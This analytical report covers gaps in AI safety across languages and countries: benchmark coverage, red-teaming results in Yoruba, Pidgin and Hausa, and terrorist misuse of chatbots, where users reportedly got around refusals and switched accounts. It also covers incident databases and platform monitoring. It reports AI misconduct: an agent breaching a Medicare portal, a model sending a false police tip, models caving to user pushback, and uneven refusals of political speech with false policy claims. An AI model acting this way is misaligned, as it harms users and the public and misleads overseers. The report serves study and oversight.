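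Testing in one language is not very expensive. RTP-LX, a benchmark in 28 languages, paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. Suppose a test has 400 prompts, each prompt takes 15 minutes to write, and two graders each spend three minutes on every answer. At the top rate, the first round would cost $7,560 (140 hours × $54) and each later round, which needs only grading, would cost $2,160 (40 hours × $54). Finding and managing the testers would cost extra.

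### What the existing benchmarks cover

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Ten measure general ability, such as answering questions, and 27 measure safety. Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks do. So researchers have already found ways to collect good material in these languages, but have used that material more often to measure ability than safety.

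Speakers of the language wrote all the material in only eight of the 37 benchmarks. Most of the others combine native speakers' writing with translated or machine-generated text. Eighteen of the safety benchmarks do not account for dialect or code-mixing, and only five systematically measure how often a system rejects harmless text.

The language counts are more reliable than the quality judgements. A second person scored 12 of the benchmarks and agreed exactly with the first scorer on 51% of the scores. Dialect coverage was among the points they agreed on least.

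Many benchmarks also report averages that hide large differences. In a test of moderation tools for Singapore, which used a measure that combines precision and recall, WildGuard scored 79% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2% on Tamil. Tools can still score well on languages with little digital text. In a contest to detect hate speech in four languages, the best system for Bodo, spoken mainly in north-eastern India, did slightly better than the best one for English. The organisers attributed this partly to more consistent labelling of the Bodo posts.

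A test written by native speakers can still be unbalanced. About two-thirds of the people who wrote prompts for an Arabic benchmark came from Egypt, so it may leave out questions that people in Morocco or Iraq would ask.

### How much worse are the answers?

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, including 38% in Igbo. The paper reviews 207 studies, but these figures come from only one of them, a 2024 test of GPT-4 in 19 languages. The paper also opens by claiming that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs in Javanese, but it cites the same study, which was published before GPT-5 was released. The figures were alarming for GPT-4 but are weak evidence about current models. The review's other main finding is that only 18 of the 207 studies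 meaningfully tested low-resource languages.

More recent work complicates this picture. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, put 400 openly harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They wrote more than half of the requests specifically about Nigeria. A native linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the Pidgin by hand. Two native speakers per language then graded a sample of 2,160 answers, 120 for each model in each language.

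| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Pidgin | Harmful answers, Yoruba | Yoruba prompts understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

Qwen3 understood hardly any of the requests in Yoruba, which may be why it seems to be the safest model in that language. GPT-4o Mini understood most of them and gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English. With 120 answers in each language, that difference is too large to be chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything and was no worse in either Nigerian language than in English, so the gap is not inevitable.

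The comprehension scores are flawed. GPT-4o Mini scored only 50% in English, which it obviously understands, perhaps because the graders counted some refusals as failures to understand. But some of the Yoruba answers were clearly failures, such as those that only repeated the prompt.

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, and it refused every one. But 96% of the refusals were in very poor Hausa, and the model was little help with harmless questions. Another AI model, Gemini, graded the answers, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if native speakers had graded them. A company that looked only at the refusal rate would have concluded that the model was ready for Hausa speakers. It might also have missed the danger that the next version could learn enough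 Hausa to answer harmful requests without learning to refuse them.

The choice of prompts can even reverse which language appears safer. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 75 standard harmful prompts. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did both the translation and the grading. Anyanwu and colleagues tested the same model with Nigerian requests and got harmful answers 34% of the time in English. In Yoruba, both tests found harmful answers to about a tenth of prompts. Safety training may cover the standard English prompts well but miss insults and stereotypes about Nigerian ethnic groups in any language.

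The gap, where it exists, has some possible explanations. Developers often train a model using a second model that scores its answers, and Lucas and colleagues report that in low-resource languages these scoring models pick the better answer only about half the time, no better than chance. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that, in the models it examines, harmful prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns that English safety training produces, though this is a correlation and may not be the cause.

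The strongest models have improved a great deal. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark from July, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores across four languages, including English. On a scale from 0 to 1, twelve other models scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English alone, which implies an average drop of about 0.04 in the other three languages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that drop was about 0.16. An AI model graded the answers, and the benchmark cannot show what weaknesses remain in models with perfect scores.

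The gap has therefore probably closed in some languages for openly harmful requests to the best models. It is uncertain whether it has also closed in Hausa or Santali for the best models of late 2026. The Nigerian and Hausa tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest assistants. But a local business that wants a cheap chatbot may still choose a small or older model, and the gap can be large for those models.

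### Tests by governments and a new network

Governments have also organised tests in several languages. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, ran a red-teaming challenge with participants from nine Asian countries. The participants tried to get four models to produce stereotypes about their own societies, in English and their own languages. People who live in a society can recognise an insult about a region or caste that a foreign tester would read as an ordinary description. But participants in a contest look for failures, so the number they find does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter one.

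In 2025 an international group of government AI institutes published the results of a joint test, led by Singapore, of the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The test covered ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, and used more than 6,000 translated prompts. Both people and an AI model graded the answers, so the institutes could check how reliable the automatic grades were in each language. A test like this makes languages easier to compare than a contest does.

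Few of the countries that most need such tests have an institute to run them. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said in February 2026 that Kenya was the international group's only member from the Global South. He was speaking at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, during a summit in New Delhi. The network's founders are Digital Futures Lab and a centre at IIT Madras, both in India; ITS Rio in Brazil; International Innovation Corps; and the Global Center on AI Governance, which is also setting up an African hub on AI safety with the University of Cape Town.

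The network announced five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
- tests of AI tools that give health information

The health tests could help most with a case like the fever syrup, where the mother asked a reasonable question and got a wrong answer. Most safety benchmarks instead measure whether a model refuses bad requests or detects abusive text.

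The day before the launch, major AI companies had committed to sharing data about how people use their models and to measuring performance in many languages. Digital Watch quotes Amir Banifatemi of the technology firm Cognizant, who doubted that goodwill would be enough: "there is no penalty of not being safe". Natasha Crampton of Microsoft raised the practical difficulty of keeping careful local testing going across thousands of languages. At the invented price of $7,560, a first round in 1,000 languages would cost about $7.6 million. A large AI company could afford that, but finding qualified testers in every language would be much harder.

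### Answers that nobody complains about

Suppose someone in Brisbane asks an assistant for a flyer criticising the king of Thailand, and it refuses. The user may assume that it refuses all such requests. To discover otherwise, someone has to make the same request about other leaders and compare the answers.

In March 2026, the Oversight Board used this method to test ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Its paper *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems critical of authorities in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. They refused 34% of the same requests about authorities in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which punish such criticism.

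Some models would have misled users further by saying they had a general policy against criticising named leaders, since they wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles. When asked for an opinion, models were more likely to advise against joining protests in the restrictive countries, often because of the danger.

The Board collected 13,524 answers, and its software's classification of refusals matched people's 97% of the time. The difference in refusals is therefore real for these models, several of which now have successors, but its cause is less clear. Developers may have restricted the models deliberately, or the models may have learned caution from their training data. With only five places in each group, some other difference between the groups could also matter. The Board asked every question in English from Australia, querying the models directly with some of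 the usual filters switched off, so a Thai person using a chatbot might see different results.

Changing the language instead of the leader can reveal other differences, which a user who speaks only one of the languages would not notice. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT's English answer was that people do not generally consider China a democracy, while its Chinese answer was that it depends on the definition.

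None of the ten places the Board tested is in Africa. Specialists quoted in ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern* expect similar inconsistency on African politics, partly because much less has been written online about Cameroon's Anglophone crisis or the war in Tigray than about comparable Western events. Their argument is plausible, but they were reacting to the Board's study and had not tested it themselves.

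AfricTivistes, a pan-African civic group, and Democracy Reporting International ran such a test in April 2025, five months after Senegal's 2024 parliamentary election. They asked five chatbots 14 questions about the election in French and Wolof, according to AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections*. ChatGPT-4o and Claude did relatively well but still had shortcomings. Fourteen questions are too few to compare the chatbots precisely. A group could easily run the same test a month before a vote, when a company would still have time to correct a wrong polling date.

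The sources that chatbots cite may also be skewed. In an analysis carried by allAfrica (2026), Hezron Ochiel examined 1,083 citations in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity about humanitarian problems in ten African countries. Organisations based in the country concerned accounted for 5.5% of the citations, and the United Nations and other multilateral bodies for 68.8%. The answers may still have been accurate, since UN agencies often rely on local reports, but a user who asks about a new outbreak of violence may miss a warning from a local group that noticed it first.

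### What a failure rate leaves out

A test can find only the kinds of failure its authors thought to look for. City doctors who write test scenarios, for example, may not know how a village mother measures a dose of syrup. Companies can reduce this problem by taking scenarios from clinics, tiplines and user complaints, and by giving testers time to explore without a script.

Most tests also stop after one answer, so they miss what happens when a user replies. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models on climate science in 13 languages (allAfrica, 2026). The best models answered most questions correctly but often abandoned established facts as soon as a user disagreed. An assistant might likewise give a parent the right dose, then agree to a larger one when the parent insists that it is too small.

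To estimate harm, a company has to combine even an accurate failure rate with data on how often people make each kind of request. GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers to 41% of the Yoruba requests, but few people make such requests. If one Yoruba conversation in 10,000 contained one, there would be about 41 harmful answers in a million conversations. A much lower failure rate on a common question can cause more harm. If parents asked 500,000 questions a year about children's medicines and 1% of the answers were dangerous, that would be 5,000 dangerous answers, though some parents would check the packet or ask a pharmacist. The company has data on what people ask, which outside testers usually lack.

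Good test results can also overstate how reliable a model is. If a model makes no mistakes on 75 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 4%. And if a company trains its model on a published benchmark, its score may improve even though it still answers similar questions badly, so testers should keep some prompts private.

Before a test, a company should also decide what failure rate would delay a release in that language and who has the authority to delay it.

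## Harms that outsiders found first

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, asked former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist terrorist group based in north-eastern Nigeria, how it was using AI assistants. She published her findings on 10 July 2026. The conflict involving Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* (2026). The companies that make the assistants had monitoring software and investigators, but this account of the misuse came from Juelich, who had no access to their records.

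### What the former members described

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine, a US military publication about security in Africa, reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Juelich says in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that people talked to her because she had worked on the subject for almost ten years.

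Until then, most experts had studied what militants posted in online forums and Telegram groups, and had concluded that militants used AI mainly for propaganda. Propagandists want an audience, so this method was likely to find them and to miss a commander who privately asked an AI assistant for technical help.

The interviewees said Boko Haram members had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after attacks, for help with weapons, explosives and tactics. Both of Boko Haram's rival factions, one of which is affiliated with the Islamic State group, had set up small units to question the assistants. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions up. Foreign trainers linked to the Islamic State had given the affiliated faction laptops, paid subscriptions and lessons. The assistants sometimes refused, but trained users told Juelich they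 could usually get around refusals, and they changed accounts if a company blocked one.

### Up to three and a half years

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 2023 | Islamic State trainers begin teaching the affiliated faction to use AI |
| Mostly 2024 | Members use AI in the ways they later described |
| Mid-2025 | Latest use mentioned |
| 2025, perhaps into 2026 | Juelich interviews former members |
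| 10 July 2026 | The study comes out |

*Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) is the source for the date of the latest use. It also reports that one former commander first saw OpenAI's logo at a training session. The interview dates are less certain because France 24 puts the last interview in mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026.

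If the training began in early 2023, the public learned of it three and a half years later. Even the use at the end of 2024 became public only after 18 months. These figures are upper limits on how long the companies themselves took to detect the harm, because a company may have noticed it earlier without disclosing it.

Some of this delay is hard to avoid because members have to leave the group before they can speak safely, and a researcher then has to find them, win their trust and compare their stories. But if France 24 is right, about a year passed between the last interview and publication. Researchers can shorten that part of the delay by warning companies privately as soon as they have solid evidence.

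The companies had replaced most of these models by the time the study appeared. According to ASIS, they told The New York Times that their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024. Juelich did not test the current safeguards, but Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog that works with the United Nations, had done so that month. It sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests modelled on real terrorist cases. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, though the models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives. An average over 27 models is a poor measure of the safest ones, but a trained group can choose the weakest.

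### What the companies may have seen

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its systems should refuse requests for help with weapons or violence, and that it can close accounts, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic described its automated safeguards, its investigators and its outside partners, and said that "no single company can counter these threats alone". In the answers the newspaper reports, neither company said whether it had noticed Boko Haram.

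Software at some of the companies had probably detected particular requests or users, since the former members remembered refusals and blocked accounts. It is much less clear whether anyone at the companies connected the accounts, worked out who was behind them or warned anyone in Nigeria. Neither the interviews nor the companies' threat reports can settle this, because people who lose an account do not learn what the company knew, and the reports cover only selected cases.

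The group was also hard to detect. Trainers had installed VPNs on the laptops, which can make a user in Nigeria appear to be somewhere else, and contacts abroad helped manage the accounts and subscriptions. A company that reviewed every conversation that appeared to come from Nigeria could therefore have missed these users completely. Some of their questions were general ones that anyone might ask. They also had six assistants to choose from, so a user whose question was refused could put it to a competitor's assistant. The first company would see only that the user stopped asking after the refusal, and might count that as a success.

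The companies could still search their old records for the group, if they have kept those records. Juelich could not give the companies names without endangering the people who trusted her, but a description of how the units worked might be enough for an investigator to start with.

### How much the interviews can prove

The study's 57 interviews were with only 27 people. Roughly ten of them, perhaps more, discussed AI use, judging by what Juelich told Al Jazeera in an article that the Dominican Republic Post republished as *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026). Some details may therefore come from only one or two people.

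The interviewees were recalling events from a year or more before. ADF Magazine reports that they were last involved with the groups in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with AI use in mid-2025 unless they heard about it from others. They may also have had reasons to slant their accounts. A former commander might exaggerate how advanced his unit was, blame foreigners for its worst ideas, or say more about AI because the interviewer was interested in it.

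It is harder still to know what the assistants' answers achieved. *«Ρώτα το Grok»* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos, points out that the accounts do not prove that every answer was accurate or every attempt successful. If a group's attacks improved during 2024, its members' extra year of experience could also explain the improvement. Juelich did not measure how much AI had helped, or claim that it had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

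The basic claim that both factions used AI in their operations is much better supported. Members of the rival factions described different trainers but told similar stories. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. Tech Against Terrorism had also got into an online forum where Islamic State supporters were teaching each other to use AI and bypass its safeguards. A company can start looking for the users before it knows how much its assistant helped them.

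### How a discovery reaches the company

Police often find this kind of misuse after an attack or an arrest, in chat logs on a suspect's phone. According to DW, an expert told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings and forensic reports increasingly contain such logs, though security agencies often keep the details to themselves. In one public case, a 16-year-old in Finland used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto before stabbing classmates in May 2025. This kind of detection depends on the police catching someone, keeping the phone and sharing what they find, so it will work badly in territory that an armed group controls.

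A journalist's request for comment may be the fastest way for a deployer to learn of a harm. The request goes to a press office, which usually has a deadline and some access to senior managers, while an ordinary user's complaint can sit in a queue for weeks. Facebook's reaction to the open letter from Myanmar suggests how much publicity can speed up a response. But newspapers choose stories that will interest their readers. Papers everywhere report on terrorists using famous chatbots, but even those in a country's own capital might not cover a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of fever syrup in a regional language.

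Two proposals would make sharing discoveries about terrorism more routine. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, wants a centre where company representatives and officials with security clearance could combine what they know. Hersman told the Washington Examiner that a company may see suspicious behaviour, an intelligence agency may have secret reports and a researcher may have interviews, but nobody can combine them safely. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) proposes a similar system to collect reports of AI misuse, check them and send the results back to AI companies and governments. It could be run through the technology industry's existing forum on terrorism, which already shares digital fingerprints of terrorist videos and images. Those fingerprints are little help with conversations, so Heath wants the forum to share patterns of misuse as well.

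Heath, a consultant who tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, also found that none of the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a separate risk. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only in connection with chemical, biological and similar weapons. A pipeline would be more useful if someone at each company were responsible for reading its output.

Requiring security clearance would exclude most of the people who first notice harm in countries where a deployer has no staff. A Nigerian researcher or aid worker is unlikely to have clearance, and may not want to be known for passing information to a foreign government. Either body would need a way to take reports from non-members, and neither would be the right place for the nurse in the invented dosing case to report.

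### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026, people on the social network X were asking its built-in assistant, Grok, to alter photos of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared almost undressed. Grok posted many of the pictures as public replies, where the victims and everyone else could see them, so nobody had to interview former users to discover the problem. Complaints came from many countries. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day.

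Malaysia's communications regulator said it had sent notices to X and to xAI, Grok's developer, earlier that month. In its view, their replies relied too heavily on users to report the images and did not address the risks in the product's design. By the time a victim reports an image, other people may already have copied it.

On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The two blocks probably added to the pressure on X, but regulators in Britain and California had also opened investigations that week, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. Both Asian governments had restored access by early February.

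This case was easy to detect because the harm was visible and an altered photo needs no translation. The company almost certainly knew about it by January, so the governments' main contribution was to make it act. A block gets a company's attention, as it did in Myanmar and Sri Lanka, but it is crude because it cuts off every user, including those trying to report something. Governments also block platforms to silence their critics.

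### Delays without a language barrier

News of an incident can travel slowly even between organisations that share a language. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

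In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic later disclosed the case along with other unintended actions Claude took during evaluations and internal use.

The police had the false tip all along, but it was marked as spam, and they had no obvious reason to suspect that an AI system had written it. Anthropic could connect the tip to its model only after someone looked at the records. The nurse and the company in the fever syrup example are in a similar position, except that in Philadelphia both sides worked in English and the company knew whom to call.

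These two cases are well known partly because they came to light late, so they don't show how long such delays usually last. They suggest that translators would remove only part of the delay in countries where a deployer has no staff. New laws that set deadlines for reporting serious incidents could speed up disclosure, but only after someone has recognised the incident.

### How public databases collect incidents

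Several public databases record AI incidents so that developers and governments can learn from them. One of them, the AI Incident Database, accepts reports from anyone. Its human editors decide whether each report, usually a news story, describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. In 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 reports (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024).

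The editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. This is broader than the OECD's definition because it includes near misses and unproven harms. The editors also record "issues", which are harms that have yet to occur or come to light and are similar to what the OECD calls hazards.

Deciding what counts as one incident can be hard. A propaganda campaign may last for years, a journalist may combine several events in one article, and a popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people. For such cases, the editors have proposed recording "variants" of a known incident that share its cause, its type of harm and the AI system involved. In the fever syrup example, 300 sick children might appear as one incident, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the amount of harm.

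The database accepted reports only in English until August 2022. *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (McGregor and Varela, 2022) announced that the database would accept them in 133 languages and translate them by machine. The website was at first available only in English and Spanish, because the team had people who could correct translations in those two languages. The 133 languages included Hausa and Amharic but not Santali or Kanuri, a language many people speak in the part of Nigeria where Boko Haram began.

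The OECD's monitor relies more on software to summarise news articles and classify the events in them. This is quick, but the software can overstate what a source found. The OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* classifies the case as an incident because the uses "have directly contributed to harm, including fatalities and successful attacks". That is more than Juelich claimed. The page labels this text as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but someone who only counts the monitor's entries would see neither the label nor the warning.

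A database built from news reports will rarely be a company's first warning of a single event, but it can be more useful for spotting repetition. If a chatbot gives similar bad advice in Peru, Kenya and Nepal, a local newspaper in each country may report it as an oddity, while a database editor who reads all three stories may notice the pattern.

### Why so few entries come from Africa

African countries accounted for about 4.2% of the AI Incident Database's entries and 1.3% of the OECD monitor's between February 2020 and July 2026, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's population. Its low share could mean that Africans use AI less, that AI harms them less often when they do use it, or that fewer of the harms become public.

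The three explanations multiply together:

Africa's share of entries = its share of users × relative harm × relative reporting

Relative harm is harm per user in Africa divided by the world average. Relative reporting is the chance that a harm in Africa gets an entry, divided by the world average. Suppose Africans are half as likely as the average person to use AI, so they make up 9% of users. This figure is invented, but it allows a rough calculation of how poor the reporting would have to be.

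| Harm per user, compared with the world average | Relative reporting, AI Incident Database | Relative reporting, OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| The same | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Double | 0.23 | 0.07 |

If African users each suffered half as much harm as users elsewhere, low use and low harm would together explain nearly all of the AI Incident Database's figure. Harm per user could be that low, because some well-known kinds of incident, such as self-driving car crashes, can hardly happen where the technology is absent. But it could also be higher than average, since some models are less safe in African languages. People can also be harmed by AI they don't use, as victims might be if an armed group used it to carry out an attack.

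The gap between the two databases is more informative, with one having three times the African share of the other. Both cover the same continent over the same years, so the gap must come from what each database counts and where its compilers look for cases, not from differences in use or harm. Iradukunda notes that the AI Incident Database's compilers make a point of searching regional sources, including African news outlets and fact-checkers, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The databases also differ in size, so the one with the lower African share does not necessarily have fewer African cases.

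Iradukunda thinks low reporting is an important cause. Both databases depend on public reports, and monitoring of AI harms in Africa is still underdeveloped. Most African entries concern deepfakes, scams and other harms involving information, which are easy to discover because someone has published or sent the evidence. Harm inside a hospital or a welfare office is harder to see. This interpretation is reasonable, although scams may also be the most common kind of AI harm in Africa.

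Better data could distinguish between the three explanations. A household survey can measure how many people use AI. To estimate harm, researchers could ask a random sample of clinics or users about their experiences, including those that never reached the news, and then check how many of the confirmed cases appear in the databases. If 50 clinics had each confirmed a case and only one of those cases appeared, underreporting would be a serious problem even if total harm was small.

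### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many cases are missing from both. Suppose that one list of AI incidents in a country has 40 cases, another has 25, and ten cases appear on both. The first list includes ten of the second list's 25 cases, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all the cases in the country, then its 40 cases imply a total of 100. The general formula is

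N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of cases they share. Together the lists contain 55 different cases (40 + 25 − 10), so an estimated 45 are on neither. Biologists count fish in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next.

With only ten shared cases, the true total could be anywhere from about 60 to 130 through chance alone. If the compilers missed two of the ten matches, perhaps because the reports spelled a town's name differently, the estimate would rise to 125 (40 × 25 / 8).

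The formula also assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second list. This is a poor assumption if both lists depend on the news, because a widely reported incident will probably reach both and an unreported one will reach neither. The lists then share too many cases, which makes the estimated total too low.

Suppose 200 incidents took place but only 50 reached the news, and two lists are drawn independently from the news alone. If one list includes 40 of those 50 incidents and the other includes 25, they will share about 20 (0.8 × 0.5 × 50), so the formula gives a total of 50 (40 × 25 / 20). That is correct for incidents in the news but leaves out the other 150. In the earlier example, an estimate of 100 from two news-based lists would likewise be closer to the number of reported incidents than to the number that happened, and the 45 uncounted cases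 would mostly be news stories missing from both lists.

The estimated total can also be too high if the lists cover such different sources that they share very few cases. This could happen if one list covered Nigeria's English-language newspapers and the other covered Hausa radio. An estimate from the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor is more likely to be too low, since both rely on public reports.

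The best second list to compare with a company's own records comes from groups that learn about harm in some other way, such as clinics, legal aid offices or tiplines. If a nurses' association collected 25 cases of dangerous dosing answers and the company had found five of them, its recall on those cases would be 20%. If the company had found 40 cases altogether, the estimated total would be 200 (40 × 25 / 5). Both figures would be rough, because the nurses would mainly see children who became ill enough to need a clinic. If none of the 25 cases were in the company's records, its recall on them would be 0%, and the total could not be estimated because the formula would divide by zero.

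## What decides which countries a company watches

At the end of 2019, Facebook staff sorted the world's countries into four tiers for the coming year's elections. This became public through documents that Haugen disclosed in 2021, which Platformer's *The tier list* describes.

| Tier | Countries | What Facebook provided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously, dashboards, and alerts to local election officials |
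| 1 | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar help, but less enforcement and no alerts outside the election period |
| 2 | 22 others | No war rooms |
| 3 | The rest of the world | Review of election posts that moderators escalated |

About 165 countries were in the lowest tier, where Facebook looked at an election post only if a moderator had escalated it. Moderators could hardly escalate posts in languages that none of them read.

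Even in top-tier countries, monitoring had large gaps. An internal study of the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation with ties to India's government, found that much of the content went unflagged because Facebook had no classifiers for Hindi or Bengali. Its writers had not yet proposed designating the RSS under Facebook's rules, because of "political sensitivities". A company may therefore monitor a large market more closely but also be more cautious about acting on what it finds. In a 2024 test that APC describes, Meta approved 14 of 22 advertisements containing anti-Muslim abuse, written in English and four Indian languages.

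In 2019 Facebook also began ranking countries by their risk of violence. It put Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia in the highest group for 2020, but had no misinformation classifier for any of them. By December 2020, it had placed language experts in six of ten tier-one countries and in none of the tier-two countries. Facebook could therefore identify a country as dangerous long before it could monitor it.

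One internal note said it typically took a year to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement after a country became a priority. It recommended building classifiers where violence was continuing and using quicker tools where violence was likely to be temporary. That is a sensible way to use a small team, but a previously calm country will have no classifier when fighting starts.

### What raises or lowers a country's share

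Facebook spent 2.8 million hours in 2020 looking for false or misleading information in the United States, according to Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021). The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the figure, put the worldwide total at about 3.2 million hours, so the US share was about 87%. The New York Times reported that North America had about 10% of Facebook's daily users, so the United States got at least 60 times as many hours per user as the rest of the world ((87 ÷ 10) ÷ (13 ÷ 90) ≈ 60).

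Facebook objected that these hours excluded its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The United States also had a presidential election that year. Both points make the gap less extreme than it looks, but neither comes close to explaining a 60-fold difference.

Publicity also matters. Wong (2021), in *The Facebook loophole that lets world leaders deceive and harass their citizens*, examined internal records of more than 30 cases of political manipulation in 25 countries, all detected by Facebook's own staff. The company gave priority to cases that attracted the media or affected rich countries. In small and poor countries, people with the authority to act let major abuses continue after staff had detected them.

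A crisis can quickly change how closely a company watches a country. Before the 2018 riots in Sri Lanka, Facebook had two people to review posts in Sinhala, according to APC. Six months after the riots, it had 57 moderators covering the country.

Cutting costs can reduce the attention a company gives a country, even if no one decides to neglect it. In May 2019 an internal note announced that Facebook would make hate speech harder to report and would automatically close some reports if few people had seen the post. Reviewers were rejecting 75% of hate speech reports, so the policy would have saved a lot of work. But posts in a small language usually have few viewers, even when they reach everyone in a village. The 75% also includes decisions by reviewers who may not have understood the posts.

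Miranda Sissons, then Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that unequal effort follows the UN Guiding Principles, under which companies should address the most severe harms first. The principles do justify ranking countries by danger, and equal effort in Iceland and Sudan would make no sense. But the records suggest that Facebook also ranked countries by publicity and wealth, which the principles don't justify.

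### Meta's published criteria

Facebook published its criteria for ranking countries at risk in October 2021, the same month the press reported on the tiers. Staff review the ranking every six months, according to *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (Sissons and Isaac, 2021). They assess long-term conditions using more than 60 sources, such as the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts deaths in armed conflicts. They also consider how central Facebook's apps are to a society, how fast use is growing, and current events such as elections or outbreaks of violence.

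These are good criteria, but Facebook published neither their weights nor the resulting list. The post also shows that some of the help came late. In 2021, Facebook hired its first moderators for Kinyarwanda, the language of the Rwandan genocide's radio broadcasts. It had hired Tigrinya reviewers by then, but Tigrinya was not among the seven languages it listed for automatic hate speech detection, although the war in Tigray had been going on for almost a year.

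For elections, Meta considers the type of vote, the country's size relative to its user base, the risk of political violence, threats to vulnerable groups, and its own "operational capacity". Considering capacity could lead Meta either to add staff where it has too few or to choose countries where it already has enough. In 2024, more than 70 countries held national elections, and Trusted Partners supported Meta's election work in 25 countries.

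Meta has separate procedures for emergencies. Its *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2022) gives no threshold for designating a crisis. Staff can also designate a place as a "temporary high-risk location", where stricter rules apply to some violent content (Meta, *How we assess and prepare for global risks*).

The latest account of these procedures in use is Meta (2026), which covers 2025. The company coordinated crisis responses in countries including Cameroon, Libya, Madagascar, Nepal and Tanzania, and prepared for elections in Côte d'Ivoire, Iraq and Myanmar, among others. Through its research, it also identified a risk that armed groups would recruit children in Sudan, and sent warnings to about a million young users there. These countries are a wider range than the old top tiers, but Meta does not say how many staff it assigned to each or which countries it considered and left out.

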